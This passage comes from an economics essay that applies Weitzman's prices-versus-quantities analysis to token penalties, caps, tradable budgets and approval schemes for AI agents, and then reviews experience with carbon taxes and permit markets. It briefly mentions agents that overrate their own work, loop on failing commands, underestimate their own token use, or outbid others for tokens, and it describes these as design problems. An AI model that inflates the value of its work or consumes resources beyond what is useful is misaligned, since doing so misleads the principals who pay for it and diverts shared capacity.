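This result assumes that a given amount of work is split among more agents. A company may instead add agents because it has more work, and every new agent then adds to the load on the server. Suppose each agent has a whole job of its own, with a marginal benefit of 12 + θ − r, and all of them share a server on which marginal harm rises slowly, at 2 + 0.25R. The penalty is then better only if b is greater than d[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between the agents' shocks. If the shocks are independent, the penalty is better for any number of agents, as long as it leaves every agent some work to do. If the correlation is 0.5,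 quotas do equally well at seven agents and better beyond that. A company that adds similar agents may therefore need to switch from a penalty to quotas, even if the agents and the server stay the same.

### How alike copies are

Weitzman expected the correlation to be close to 1 when producers are much alike and use similar technology. Copies of one AI model are about as alike as producers can be, but they may be working on different tasks, and much of an agent's demand for tokens depends on its task.

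The best evidence on how much copies have in common concerns their mistakes, not their use of resources. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging their answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Almost all of this correlation came from the model's average error on each question. Once the researchers subtracted that average, the copies' remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated.

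If resource demand behaves in the same way, the correlation depends mainly on how the principal hands out the work. If thirty copies attempt the same job and it is harder than expected, it will be harder for all of them at once, so the principal should treat them as one agent. Copies working on unrelated jobs share only the model's general tendency to use too many or too few tokens. Once the principal knows that tendency, it is no longer a shock, and the principal can adjust the charge to account for it.

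Some shocks would still reach all the copies at once. An ambiguous line in a shared prompt might send every agent down the same wrong path, and a broken tool might start them all retrying. Switching all the agents to a model that uses more tokens would also raise their demand at once, by an amount the company might not have foreseen. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5 on the same programming problems. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on problems that all of them solved as on problems that none did.

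Asking the agents for a forecast would not help much. In the same study, the correlation between the models' predictions of their own token use and their actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models guessed too low. Limits based on these forecasts would therefore be too low for every agent.

Agents that talk to each other may also become more alike. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared hardly changed.

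Using several different models helps, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.591 across questions, so thirty agents counted as only about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about double what the baselines predicted. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or basic design, and between more accurate models. A company that buys only the best models may therefore get less variety than the number of brands suggests.

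A principal can measure how much the shocks cancel from its own records, without settling these questions in theory. It can compare the variance of the agents' average use, from one round of work to the next, with the variance of a single agent's use. If a single agent's use has a standard deviation of two million tokens and the group's average has one of a million, the ratio of the variances is a quarter, so the group's average varies as much as that of four independent agents. With the steep harm in the first example, that would be just enough to favour a penalty over separate quotas. The data have to come from a period without binding caps, since a binding cap hides the shocks.

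### Separate quotas, a common pool and tradable budgets

Tradable permits can also enforce a fixed total. In a footnote, Weitzman called Dales's version better in theory than separate quotas. He made the same point about scarce petrol, where he thought it best to hand out ration tickets and let people resell them.

With tradable budgets, an agent with an easy job passes tokens to an agent with a hard one until one more token is worth the same to both. Total use and harm stay the same. The gain over separate quotas is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n)/(2b). The table gives the average net benefit for ten agents with steep harm.

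| Correlation between agents' shocks | Separate quotas ($) | Penalty of $9.50 ($) | Tradable budgets ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.50 | 13.90 | 14.30 |
| 0.5 | 12.50 | 11.20 | 13.40 |
| 1 | 12.50 | 8.50 | 12.50 |

Tradable budgets beat the penalty in every row. The penalty's gain minus theirs equals the original formula, σ²(b − d)/(2b²), multiplied by the square bracket. So if tokens can move between agents, the original rule about slopes still applies, and having many agents is not by itself a reason to prefer a penalty. Having many agents only makes the choice between a penalty and a tradable total matter less, because independent shocks largely cancel. Trading gains nothing if the agents' shocks are identical, because no agent has tokens to spare when another needs them.

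A common pool is simpler, and probably what a company gets by default if it puts one spending limit on an account that many agents use. Its result depends on how the agents draw on it. If ten agents share 2.5 million tokens and all work at the same speed, each has used 250,000 when the pool runs dry, the same as with separate quotas. If they work one after another, and each uses tokens until more would be worth nothing to it, the pool is empty by the second or third agent. The average net benefit is then about $2.10, against $12.50 for separate quotas, because the early agents use tokens on work of little value and the rest do nothing. The models in *R³-Bench* tended to make a similar mistake, spending too much of a shared budget on the first problems.

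A pool does have one advantage over separate ceilings, which is that when one agent finishes early, the others can use its leftover tokens.

The principal can also divide a total budget itself, by estimating what each part of the work needs. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) does this for a team of agents that solves programming problems in four phases: planning, breaking the problem down, writing the program and refining it. A language model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. Ordinary software then fits a curve of diminishing returns to each phase's estimates and finds the single shadow price at which the four phases' total demand equals the budget. A phase gets nothing if its first dollar would add less quality than that price.

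On 150 problems, with a budget of half what the team would otherwise use, this method kept 94.4% of the quality of an unlimited run, compared with 88.1% when the language model divided the budget directly. With a budget of 80%, the figures were 98.1% and 94.3%. The model seems to have been better at describing each phase than at dividing the budget.

The experiment provides little evidence on how to deal with surprises. The software fixes the split before the work starts, so it can't respond to anything an agent learns while working. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also left out problems whose resource use varied a lot from run to run, which is where a market between the agents would help most.

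Agents that overrate their own work cause trouble in a market too, because an agent stuck in a loop will bid for more tokens and take them from agents with something useful to do. If worthless demand varies independently from agent to agent, trading is better than separate quotas only if the useful part of the variance is larger than the worthless part. But if the worthless demand is common to all the copies, it does no damage. If a faulty prompt makes ten agents overrate tokens by the same amount, they all bid more, the price rises, and each gets the same number of tokens as before. Under a penalty, all ten would use more at once. With steep harm and independent useful shocks, the penalty becomes worse than separate quotas when a shared error makes up about 15% of the variance in each agent's demand. This may be the strongest argument for a fixed total when the agents are copies of one model.

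### When tokens are not interchangeable

Trading leaves total harm unchanged only if a token does the same harm whichever agent uses it. The economist Roberton Williams showed in 2002 that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

Suppose two agents each have a job with a marginal benefit of 12 + θ − r, and each starts with 2.5 million tokens. One job turns out hard and the other easy. If they trade until a further token is worth the same to both, the agent with the hard job ends up with 4.5 million tokens and the other with half a million. The trade raises the total value of their work by $4. If both agents use the same server, the trade has no other effect. But if each has its own server, with a marginal harm of 2 + 3r, the trade also adds $25 of harm on one server and removes only $13 on the other. The overall result is $8 worse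 than if the agents had kept their quotas.

When each agent's tokens do separate harm like this, trading helps only if b is greater than d, which is also the condition for a penalty to be better than a quota. The penalty is then at least as good as trading, because it also lets total use rise when both jobs are hard. Tradable budgets are therefore never the best choice when each agent has its own server, but they are always at least as good as separate quotas when all agents share one. Most groups of agents are probably between these cases, for example when they share a provider but work on different customers' systems.

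Agents can also cause different kinds of harm. An agent that reads public web pages and an agent that can change a payroll database may both use a million tokens, but a principal wouldn't want the first to transfer its allowance to the second one-for-one. The principal could set an exchange rate, so that the payroll agent has to buy, say, five tokens of the other agent's allowance for each one it uses. This works if the harm per token is known and roughly constant, which may not be true for the payroll agent.

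A company can also control different agents in different ways. Weitzman gave the example of fish from a large lake and a small, productive pond. Each extra fish from the lake costs about the same to catch, so a slightly wrong price would change the catch enormously, and a quota is better. The cost per extra fish rises faster in the pond as the catch grows, so a price is better. If shocks to the lake and the pond are unrelated, a planner can decide each case separately. A company could likewise cap agents that would find a use for almost any number of tokens, such as those that search the web for background material, and charge agents that soon run out of useful work.

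### Markets among agents

Several recent proposals would have agents trade directly with each other. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents could bid for token budgets according to how urgent their work is. It also suggests lower prices when computing capacity is idle, and futures contracts for users who need guaranteed capacity. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants that want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can then spend the currency on something its own user cares about more.

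These proposals haven't been tested, and the researchers themselves see problems with them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that automated trading probably caused the sudden stock market crash of 2010, and that agents could set off something similar faster than people could step in. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. If so, tokens would go partly to the best negotiators instead of the most valuable work, which weakens the case for letting a market divide the tokens instead of a planner. A separate currency for agents would give some protection against a crash, but it wouldn't stop better negotiators from getting more tokens.

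A market between companies can also fall short when large firms hold back their bids. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, models firms that each know something about their own costs, suffer some of the damage from total pollution, and are large enough to affect prices. They bid for fewer permits than they want in order to keep the price down, so permits don't move far enough towards the firms that need them most. By Karp's formulas, permits move half as far as they should when three firms trade, which still achieves three quarters of the possible gain. With ten firms, trade achieves almost 99% of the possible gain.

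Market power has a better effect under a tax than in a permit market. A large firm bears part of the damage from its own emissions, so it cuts them slightly more than the tax alone would lead it to. This effect fades as the number of firms grows. More competition therefore improves a permit market but makes a tax work less well, and Karp concludes that competition tends to favour quotas.

This is compatible with Weitzman's result that more producers favour prices, because Weitzman and Karp count different things. Weitzman compared a price with quotas that nobody can trade, and he counted independent sources of demand. Karp's quotas are tradable, and he counted owners. In his example, the same factories could belong to a few large firms or to many small ones. A thousand agents that one company runs on unrelated jobs are many producers by Weitzman's count but a single bidder by Karp's, at least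 if the company decides what they bid.

With very many firms, Karp's ranking of taxes and quotas reduces to Weitzman's rule corrected for correlated harm. He also works out a charge that rises with the total emissions of all firms and does as well as a regulator could if it knew the average of the firms' private signals. He thinks this charge is practical only with a small number of firms, because nobody knows total emissions when each firm has to decide, and a firm can't sensibly guess what thousands of others will do. A provider that meters its own servers is in a better position because it knows the total.

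## Combining a penalty with a cap, and revising both

Weitzman thought a limit-setter could do better than a single price or a single quantity, and he called the choice between them a "second best" problem. He saw no reason in principle to exclude a two-tier price or a whole schedule. In a footnote, he admitted that he had assumed complicated messages were too costly because he could find no meaningful way to put their cost into the model. If that cost is low for AI agents, a principal may do better by combining a charge with a cap.

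### What a complicated instruction costs

A program that meters an agent's tokens can apply any schedule of charges, even if the agent doesn't know the whole schedule. After each turn, the program can show the agent the price of the next million tokens, and the agent only has to judge whether more work is worth that price. Nobody knows how well current agents would do this, because the training experiments described earlier did not vary the price.

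A customer who is billed for the charge has to be able to understand it. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, note that regulators rarely if ever use the clever pricing schemes economists have proposed, probably because the schemes are too complex for the officials who draft the rules and the firms that must follow them. But stepped rates are common. Many water and electricity utilities charge one price up to a set level of use and a higher price beyond it, so customers can evidently handle two or three steps.

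Working out the schedule is harder to avoid, because software doesn't make it any easier to estimate harm at every level of use the agent might reach. A single penalty requires an estimate only near the expected level.

### A charge below a hard stop

Suppose the agent with slowly rising harm, 2 + 0.25r dollars per million tokens, also causes a one-time loss of $40 if it uses more than nine million tokens. The demand shock θ is again +2 on hard jobs and −2 on easy ones. Without the $40 loss, the ideal amounts would be 9.6 million tokens on a hard job and 6.4 million on an easy one. With it, the agent should stop at nine million on the hard job.

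| Policy | Use on easy job (millions) | Use on hard job (millions) | Average net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 8 million | 8 | 8 | 40.00 |
| Penalty of $5 | 5 | 9 | 40.88 |
| Penalty of $3.60 and cap of 9 million | 6.4 | 9 | 41.49 |
| Ideal | 6.4 | 9 | 41.49 |

A cap used alone has to apply to both jobs, so it ends up between their ideal amounts. A penalty used alone has to be $5 to keep the hard job at nine million tokens, which is too high for the easy job. When a cap limits the hard job, the penalty can be set for the easy job alone. It is then $3.60, the harm done by the last million tokens when that job uses 6.4 million.

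The combination of a penalty and a cap matches the ideal because there are two kinds of job and two numbers to set. If we add a third, average kind, with θ at 0 and an ideal use of eight million tokens, where marginal harm is $4, no single penalty is right for both the easy and the average job. The best compromise is a penalty of $3.80, with an average loss of less than two cents compared with the ideal. If θ can be −6, 0 or +6, the best penalty is $3.40 and the average loss is 15 cents. A charge that follows the harm curve, with a stop at nine million tokens, is right for every job, however many kinds there are.

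The stop should be a little below the threshold, because software may let an agent finish a request it has already started, as happened in Avilla's market survey. Stopping at 8.8 million tokens would cost about 18 cents on each hard job, a small amount to pay to avoid the risk of losing $40.

### A price floor and a price ceiling

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined the two instruments in another way. In the simplest version, as Kennedy and colleagues describe it, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences. A firm pays a fixed penalty for each unit it emits beyond what its licences cover, and receives a smaller fixed subsidy for each licensed unit it doesn't emit.

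The price of a licence stays between the subsidy and the penalty, because nobody will pay more for a licence than the penalty for going without one, or sell one for less than the regulator's subsidy. While the price is between these limits, total emissions equal the number of licences, as under a cap. Emissions can rise above that number when the price reaches the penalty, or fall below it when the price reaches the subsidy, and in either case the scheme behaves like a tax.

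For a single agent, this becomes an allowance with a refund for unused tokens and a surcharge for extra ones. In the example with slowly rising harm and no threshold, an allowance of eight million tokens, with a refund of $3.60 per million and a surcharge of $4.40, leads the agent to use 6.4 million tokens on an easy job and 9.6 million on a hard one, which is ideal for both. With the steep harm curve (2 + 3r), an allowance of 2.5 million also leads to ideal use on both jobs if the refund is $8 and the surcharge $11. The average net benefit is then $13, compared with $12.50 for a fixed quantity and $8.50 for a penalty.

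The refund and surcharge are 80 cents apart when harm rises slowly and $3 apart when it rises quickly. If the two were equal, the scheme would be an ordinary penalty. With no refund and an unlimited surcharge, it would be a ceiling. The limit-setter therefore still needs Weitzman's slopes, but now uses them to decide how far apart to set the two prices.

In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer (1997) modelled a hybrid policy that used permits to set a target for greenhouse gas emissions and sold additional permits at a fixed "trigger" price. In the model, the best tax was worth $337 billion worldwide, the best system of permits alone $69 billion, and the best hybrid only slightly more than the tax. A hybrid with a poorly chosen target still did much better than permits alone with the same target, even when the target was as strict as 1990 emissions and the trigger price as high as $100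 per ton of carbon.

That result is useful to a principal who has to state a budget as a fixed number, perhaps because a finance department insists on one. If harm rises gradually, selling extra tokens at a set price makes up for much of the error in the number. If harm jumps at a threshold, selling extra tokens is dangerous. With a $40 loss beyond nine million tokens, an agent with an allowance of eight million and a surcharge of $4.40 would use 9.6 million on every hard job and cause the loss each time. The principal then needs an allowance, a charge on further use and, after that, a hard stop.

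### How steeply the charge should rise

In 1978, as Kennedy and colleagues explain, Weitzman proposed combining an ordinary price with a penalty for missing a quantity target. For the agent with slowly rising harm, the total charge would be 4r + 0.125(r − 8)² dollars. The next million tokens then costs 4 + 0.25(r − 8) dollars, or 2 + 0.25r. This equals the harm those tokens do, so a single agent uses the ideal amount on every job.

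The result breaks down when several agents share a server. If each agent's charge rises with its own use, an agent with a hard job pays more for its last token than one with an easy job, even though the two tokens do the same harm. Too little of the total then goes to the hard jobs. Kennedy and colleagues worked out the best schedule when every firm faces the same one. If the principal can't tell the agents' jobs apart beforehand, their formula gives a charge that should rise with an agent's own use at the rate

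d[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their shocks. For the ten agents in the earlier example with steep harm, marginal harm rises by $3 per million tokens of total use, so d is 3. The price per million tokens should then rise by $3 for each million that the agent itself uses if the shocks are independent, by $16.50 if the correlation is 0.5, and by $30 if the agents always want more at the same time. These rates look steep, but each agent uses only about 250,000 tokens, so one that uses 100,000 more than that pays just 30 cents, $1.65 or $3 more per million for its last tokens. The table gives the average net benefit of each policy.

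| Correlation between shocks | Flat penalty ($) | Tradable budgets ($) | Charge rising with the agent's own use ($) | Charge rising with total use ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.90 | 14.30 | 14.04 | 14.35 |
| 0.5 | 11.20 | 13.40 | 13.25 | 13.67 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 12.50 | 13.00 | 13.00 |

Tradable budgets do better than the rising charge when the agents differ, because they move tokens to the hard jobs, but worse when the agents are identical, because the rising charge lets total use respond when every job is hard. A charge on total use has both advantages and is the ideal policy. Roberts and Spence's scheme approaches it if the regulator issues many types of licence, each with its own pair of prices. A provider that can see the load on its own servers could charge for total use directly.

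A single schedule for all jobs should be flatter when the principal knows that some jobs are bigger than others, because a steeply rising charge penalises agents for having bigger jobs. When the known differences have as large a variance as the shocks, the best rate of increase is half what it would be without those differences. The principal can avoid the problem by giving each job its own allowance, as Weitzman's 1978 scheme does. Kennedy and colleagues thought individual schedules were too complicated for regulators, but software can issue one per job.

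They also simulated two firms with 30,000 random draws of their costs. The combined cost of pollution and of cutting it was, on average, 0.71% above the minimum with a flat tax, 0.30% with a charge that rose with each firm's emissions, and 0.21% with Roberts and Spence's two prices. These differences are small enough that a regulator might reasonably choose the flat tax for its simplicity. The worst cases differed more, at 12.2%, 2.7% and 5.0% above the minimum, respectively. Firms sometimes spent almost four times the ideal amount on cutting emissions with the flat tax, compared with about twice with the rising charge.

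An agent that sometimes overrates its work needs a charge that rises faster than harm does. On the earlier example's four equally likely jobs, where half the variance in demand was worthless and harm rose slowly, a flat penalty of $4 averaged $39 and a cap of eight million tokens averaged $40. The best straight-line charge averages $40.80. It rises by $1.50 per million tokens, six times as fast as harm, and reaches $4 at eight million. This charge would be negative below 5.3 million tokens, so the principal can make those tokens free. Use on the four jobs ranges from 6.4 to 9.6 million tokens, so the free allowance affects none of them.

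If a $40 loss also occurs beyond nine million tokens, a stop at that point brings the average to $40.74. A penalty alone would have to be $7 to prevent the loss, which would lower the average to $33.38. The allowance deals with ordinary work, the rising charge with doubtful work, and the stop with the threshold. Setting the rising charge requires an estimate of how much demand is worthless, which the principal can get only by studying repeated runs.

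### Revising the limits

Weitzman wrote that if planners could adjust their instructions continually and producers responded at once, the choice between a price and a quantity should depend on other factors. The limit-setter would correct either one whenever it turned out to be wrong.

Real revisions come in steps, and people try to anticipate them. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019), Pizer and Prest consider governments that revise their policy over time and permits that firms can use in a period other than the one they were issued for. The price of a permit today then depends on what firms expect the government to do next. If firms predict the changes accurately and the government maximises welfare, a quantity limit can produce the ideal result, but a tax can't because today's tax isn't linked to tomorrow's.

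For example, suppose an agent has a hard job this week (θ = +2) and an average one next week (θ = 0), and that harm depends on total use over both weeks, as it might if the principal has a limited budget for the fortnight. Marginal harm is 2 + 0.125T dollars, where T is the two-week total in millions of tokens, so it reaches $4 at 16 million. The principal learns only at the end of this week that the first job was hard.

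| Policy | Use in week 1 (millions) | Use in week 2 (millions) | Total net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weekly caps, with the second set after week 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 96.00 |
| Penalty of $4, rising to $4.22 after week 1 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 97.78 |
| Shared allowance of 16 million, raised to 17.6 million as the agent expects | 9.8 | 7.8 | 97.80 |
| Shared allowance of 16 million, not raised although the agent expects it | 9.8 | 6.2 | 96.36 |

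In the third row, the agent uses some of next week's tokens early because it expects the principal to see that the job was hard and add 1.6 million. It therefore values a token at $4.20 in both weeks, which is the harm the last token will do, so its use is ideal. The penalty does two cents worse because the principal set it at $4 before knowing about the hard job. If the extra tokens never arrive, the agent has too few left for the second week, and the allowance does $1.42 worse than the penalty.

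Pizer and Prest similarly find that the case for prices becomes stronger again if governments set policy inefficiently or firms don't anticipate changes well. They conclude that the choice generally depends on information and expectations, not on relative slopes. For agents, a shared allowance is therefore attractive only if the principal revises it by a rule that the agent, or the person planning its work, can predict.

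Weitzman was more sceptical of banking and borrowing (saving permits for later or using them early) in his 2018 paper. He assumed that firms know their costs, and act on them, two periods before the regulator finds out. Then either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than permits that firms can move through time. The two papers differ mainly in how soon the regulator learns what the firms know, so a principal choosing between their conclusions should compare how fast the agent spends with how fast the limits can change.

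The two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill in eleven days spent about $180 an hour, assuming a steady rate. A weekly review would have caught them after about $30,000, and an hourly one after $180. A review on Monday morning would have come too late to limit Jenkins's $1,000 of weekend spending. Software can check a limit between any two requests, so it can stop an agent quickly, but it usually can't tell whether the limit should be higher.

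A penalty gives the principal more information for this decision than a cap does. Under the $4 penalty, the agent's use shows whether the job was hard or easy, while under a cap of eight million it uses the same amount on either kind of job. However, if the principal raises next month's budget because last month's use was high, the team running the agent has a reason to use more than it needs. Kennedy and colleagues mention the same weakness in taxes that regulators keep adjusting to firms' behaviour.

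### Approving an increase

A principal can also let the agent stop at the cap and ask a person for more tokens. In the example with slowly rising harm and θ at ±2, raising the cap from eight million tokens to 9.6 million on a hard job gains $1.60, which pays for 96 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. Without a charge, the agent would use ten million tokens on easy jobs too, so it will also ask on those, and the average request is worth 80 cents, or 48 seconds. Under a $4 charge, the agent would stop at six million tokens on an easy job and ask for more only on hard jobs.

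Letting the agent request approval to exceed the cap makes more sense when jobs vary a lot. With θ at ±6, the agent never reaches eight million tokens on an easy job, and extending the cap to 12.8 million on a hard job gains $14.40, enough to pay for about 14 minutes of review. A principal would therefore do well to use a charge for ordinary variation and set the cap high enough that requests are rare and worth reading.

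The approver needs to know something that the agent's demand doesn't show. A manager who wants the work finished but doesn't bear the harm will approve any extension that adds value, so the agent will use as much as it would without a limit. If the harm falls on a shared server, its operator is better placed to decide. Weitzman raised a similar issue in government, where an executive agency might control prices while the legislature controls quantities. He thought the agency would be more flexible but might give in more easily to special interests.

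Requests for an extension also serve little purpose if the approver always says yes, because the agent, or the person running it, will plan on getting the extension, and the cap will only add the delay of asking. Another AI model could decide faster, but a copy of the same model may well share the agent's mistake about what the work is worth, since copies shared errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests. An approver that reads the log of tool calls and test results doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account, and can refuse an agent that has sent the same failing command for an hour.

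## What carbon taxes and emissions caps have shown

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, and the first large permit markets opened a few years later. Governments now have about three decades of experience with both instruments. Economists have also applied Weitzman's rule to carbon dioxide more often than to any other pollutant. For a long time most agreed that the rule favored a tax, but some have since argued that this conclusion misapplied it.

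### A pollutant that builds up

Economists call carbon dioxide a stock pollutant because it stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so the damage in any year depends on the accumulated stock. In the figures that Newell and Pizer used, people had added about 170 billion tons of carbon to the atmosphere and were adding five billion a year. Emitting 10% more in one year would have raised the stock by 0.3%, which hardly changes the harm done by the next ton. But cutting emissions by another 10% within the same year soon becomes expensive.

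A mistake in one year's emissions still matters later, because the extra carbon goes on doing harm until it decays. Newell and Pizer therefore multiplied the slope of one year's marginal harm by a persistence factor, which adds up the discounted effects in all later years. They assumed that 0.83% of the stock decays each year, that future harm is discounted at 5% a year, and that the slope of marginal harm grows by 2.5% a year, which gives a factor of about 25. Even after this correction, the marginal cost of cutting emissions rose about 7,300 times as steeply as marginal harm, down from about 184,000 times.

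With policies fixed for one year, the best cap was worth $225 million compared with no policy, and the best tax was worth $745 million, over three times as much. The tax was worth nearly five times as much as the cap when policies were fixed for ten years, and a little over twice as much when they were fixed for forty. The tax's advantage shrinks in the long run because cleaner technology makes cuts cheaper, while each additional ton does more harm in a larger and richer world. Newell and Pizer thought this could justify a tax at first and a cap later.

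### Cost shocks that last

Parsons and Taschini (2011) argued in *Stocks & Shocks* that this reasoning works only if cost shocks are temporary. An invented example shows why the length of a shock matters. A principal has an AI agent run one job a week for 50 weeks, with the usual marginal benefit of 12 + θ − r. Harm depends only on T, the year's total use in millions of tokens, and marginal harm is 2 + 0.06T. If the agent uses 2.5 million tokens every week, T is 125 and marginal harm is $9.50, as in the earlier example with steep harm. One week's use barely affects marginal harm, because each extra million tokens raises it by only six cents.

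The table compares a $9.50 penalty with a fixed 2.5 million tokens a week, when θ is +2 or −2.

| Demand shock | Penalty's gain over the year if marginal harm stayed at $9.50 ($) | Loss because marginal harm changes ($) | Penalty's advantage ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new one each week | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| The same one all year | 100 | 300 | −200 |

When each week brings a new shock, heavy and light weeks largely cancel out, so the year's total hardly changes. When the whole year is hard, the agent uses 225 million tokens under the penalty, and the last million does $15.50 of harm but is charged at $9.50. The harm from each extra million tokens is almost constant within a week, so a principal who looked only at how that harm changes within a week would choose the penalty in both cases.

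Parsons and Taschini reached a similar result by working out the cheapest way to keep emissions to a fixed total over many periods. If 50 periods remain and a shock affects only the current one, that period's emissions should absorb 49/50 of the shock and the price of emitting should absorb 1/50, which is close to what a price control does. If the shock is permanent, it affects every remaining period equally, so moving emissions between periods would not lower the total cost. The price should then absorb the whole shock while emissions stay the same, which a fixed quantity per period achieves exactly.

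They counted hot summers, strikes and dry years that limit hydroelectric power as temporary shocks, and new technology as a lasting one. They concluded only that carbon's being a stock pollutant doesn't settle whether to tax or cap it, not that governments should cap it. They also pointed out that a cap covering many years, with permits that firms can save or borrow, lets emissions respond to temporary shocks much as they would under a price.

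Newell and Pizer had included lasting shocks, 80% of which carried over from one year to the next, but their governments set policy at the outset and never revised it. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, let the government learn about each shock and adjust. This produces the correlation described earlier, in which a new technology lowers the cost of cutting emissions and the harm per tonne together. Karp and Traeger write φ (phi) for the shift in marginal harm as a share of the shift in marginal cost. In terms of resource use, the harm shock is φθ, and the covariance formula then says that a price is better only if

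d/b < 1 − 2φ

If φ is more than one half, a quantity is better however flat marginal harm is.

Suppose, in the year-long example, that the principal learns after the first week that every job this year will be hard and sets the right amounts for the other 49 weeks. Because those amounts will be higher, each million tokens used in the first week does about 75 cents more harm for every dollar of θ. In that week a fixed quantity is about $1.02 better than a penalty, even though marginal harm rises by only 1.5 cents for each million tokens the agent uses.

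Slow adoption makes φ larger because, if firms take up only part of an invention at first, its effect on today's costs is small compared with its effect on future emissions. Suppose harm in the example rises slowly, at 2 + 0.005T. With the same shock every week, φ is about 0.2 and the penalty is better. But if less than about 40% of the shock that will last for the rest of the year appears in the first week, a fixed quantity is better in that week too.

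For carbon dioxide, Karp and Traeger assumed that governments reset policy every five years. In their main case, a tax was better if at least 30% of an innovation spread within those five years. They estimated that share from patent data at about 30%, so a tax and a cap perform about equally well. The threshold rose to 53% if the climate responds strongly to emissions and to 80% if damage accelerates faster with warming. If both were true, or if the government gave much more weight to the future, a cap was better however quickly innovations spread.

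These results concern technology shocks only. Karp and Traeger left out recessions, which are usually temporary, reasoning that everyone can see them and a government can write an adjustment into the policy. Where governments don't make that adjustment, these results understate the case for a tax.

### What happened to prices under caps

The US market in sulphur dioxide permits started in 1995 with the dirtiest power stations and expanded to most others in 2000. Power stations emitted about 16 million tons in 1990 and about five million in 2010, well under the final cap of nine million, partly because of other rules. Permits mostly cost less than $200 a ton until 2003, but their price passed $1,000 in 2005 as power companies prepared for stricter regulation. Courts then overturned related regulations, and the price fell by a factor of ten over two years, according to *The Welfare Implications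 of Carbon Price Certainty* (Aldy and Armitage, 2022). By 2012 a permit was almost worthless.

Permit prices rose most sharply in RECLAIM, a market in nitrogen oxide permits that opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, power stations in the area had to run much more than usual, and prices rose 100-fold (Aldy and Armitage 2020, *The Cost-Effectiveness Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*). Firms could not save permits from quiet years for busy ones, so they had no stock to draw on. In 2001 the regulator took the power stations out of the market and let them pay $7.50 for each pound of excess emissions, in effect replacing the cap with a penalty.

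The European Union's carbon market had the opposite problem. It opened in 2005 with a three-year trial, for which governments issued permits before they had reliable figures for firms' emissions. The price reached about €30 a tonne in April 2006, then fell by more than half within weeks, after the first audited figures showed that firms had emitted less than their permits allowed. Because the cap wasn't binding and firms couldn't carry trial permits over into the next phase, the cap's shadow price was close to zero and the permits were worth almost nothing by the end of 2007.

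The price was above €25 again in mid-2008, but the recession cut emissions while governments kept issuing permits on the old schedule, and for part of 2013 the price was below €5. The EU postponed the sale of 900 million permits from 2014, set up a reserve in 2019 to absorb the surplus, and made the cap fall faster. The price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023, and a year later it was about half that.

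### What happened to emissions under taxes

A carbon tax rate changes only when the government changes it. Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at about $30 a tonne and raised it in steps to more than $100, with lower rates for industry for much of that time. In 2019, the economist Julius Andersson compared Sweden's transport emissions with those of a weighted group of similar countries. He estimated that the carbon tax and a value-added tax on fuel introduced around the same time had together cut transport emissions by almost 11%. He attributed more than half of that cut to the carbon tax.

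British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and raised it to 30 dollars by 2012. In a 2015 review, Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers estimated that the tax had cut emissions by 5% to 15% from what they would otherwise have been, with little effect on the province's overall economy. But British Columbia had also set a legal target of cutting emissions to a third below their 2007 level by 2020, and it missed that target by a wide margin. The tax reduced emissions, but it could not guarantee that they would stay under a set total.

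A 2024 systematic review by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. At least 17 of these schemes reduced emissions, by 5% to 21%, or by 4% to 15% after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The review found much less evidence on how far emissions fall when the price goes up. In Weitzman's terms, studies have shown that emissions respond to a price but haven't precisely estimated the slope b, which a government needs to predict emissions under a given tax.

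Governments can also abolish a tax. Canada's federal charge on fuels began in 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne, reached 80 dollars in 2024 and was scheduled to rise to 170 dollars in 2030. In March 2025, on his first day as prime minister, Mark Carney ended the charge for consumers from 1 April, and British Columbia dropped its consumer tax on the same date. Large industrial emitters still had to pay. A business that had chosen electric vans because of the planned 2030 price had misjudged future prices, as buyers of EU permits had.

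### Floors, ceilings and reserves

Regulators have responded to price swings by adding limits on prices, much as Roberts and Spence suggested. California's carbon market sells no permits at auction below a minimum price. Since 2021 the state has also offered firms extra permits at a fixed maximum price.

The EU chose a rule based on the number of permits in circulation. When there are more than 1,096 million, its reserve holds some back from auction, and when there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. The reserve has also cancelled permits it held above a set level. WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026), a news agency report, says 3.2 billion had been cancelled by the end of 2024, more than two years' supply at that year's cap. Since the number cancelled depends on how many permits firms leave unused, the cap no longer fixes the EU's total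 emissions in advance.

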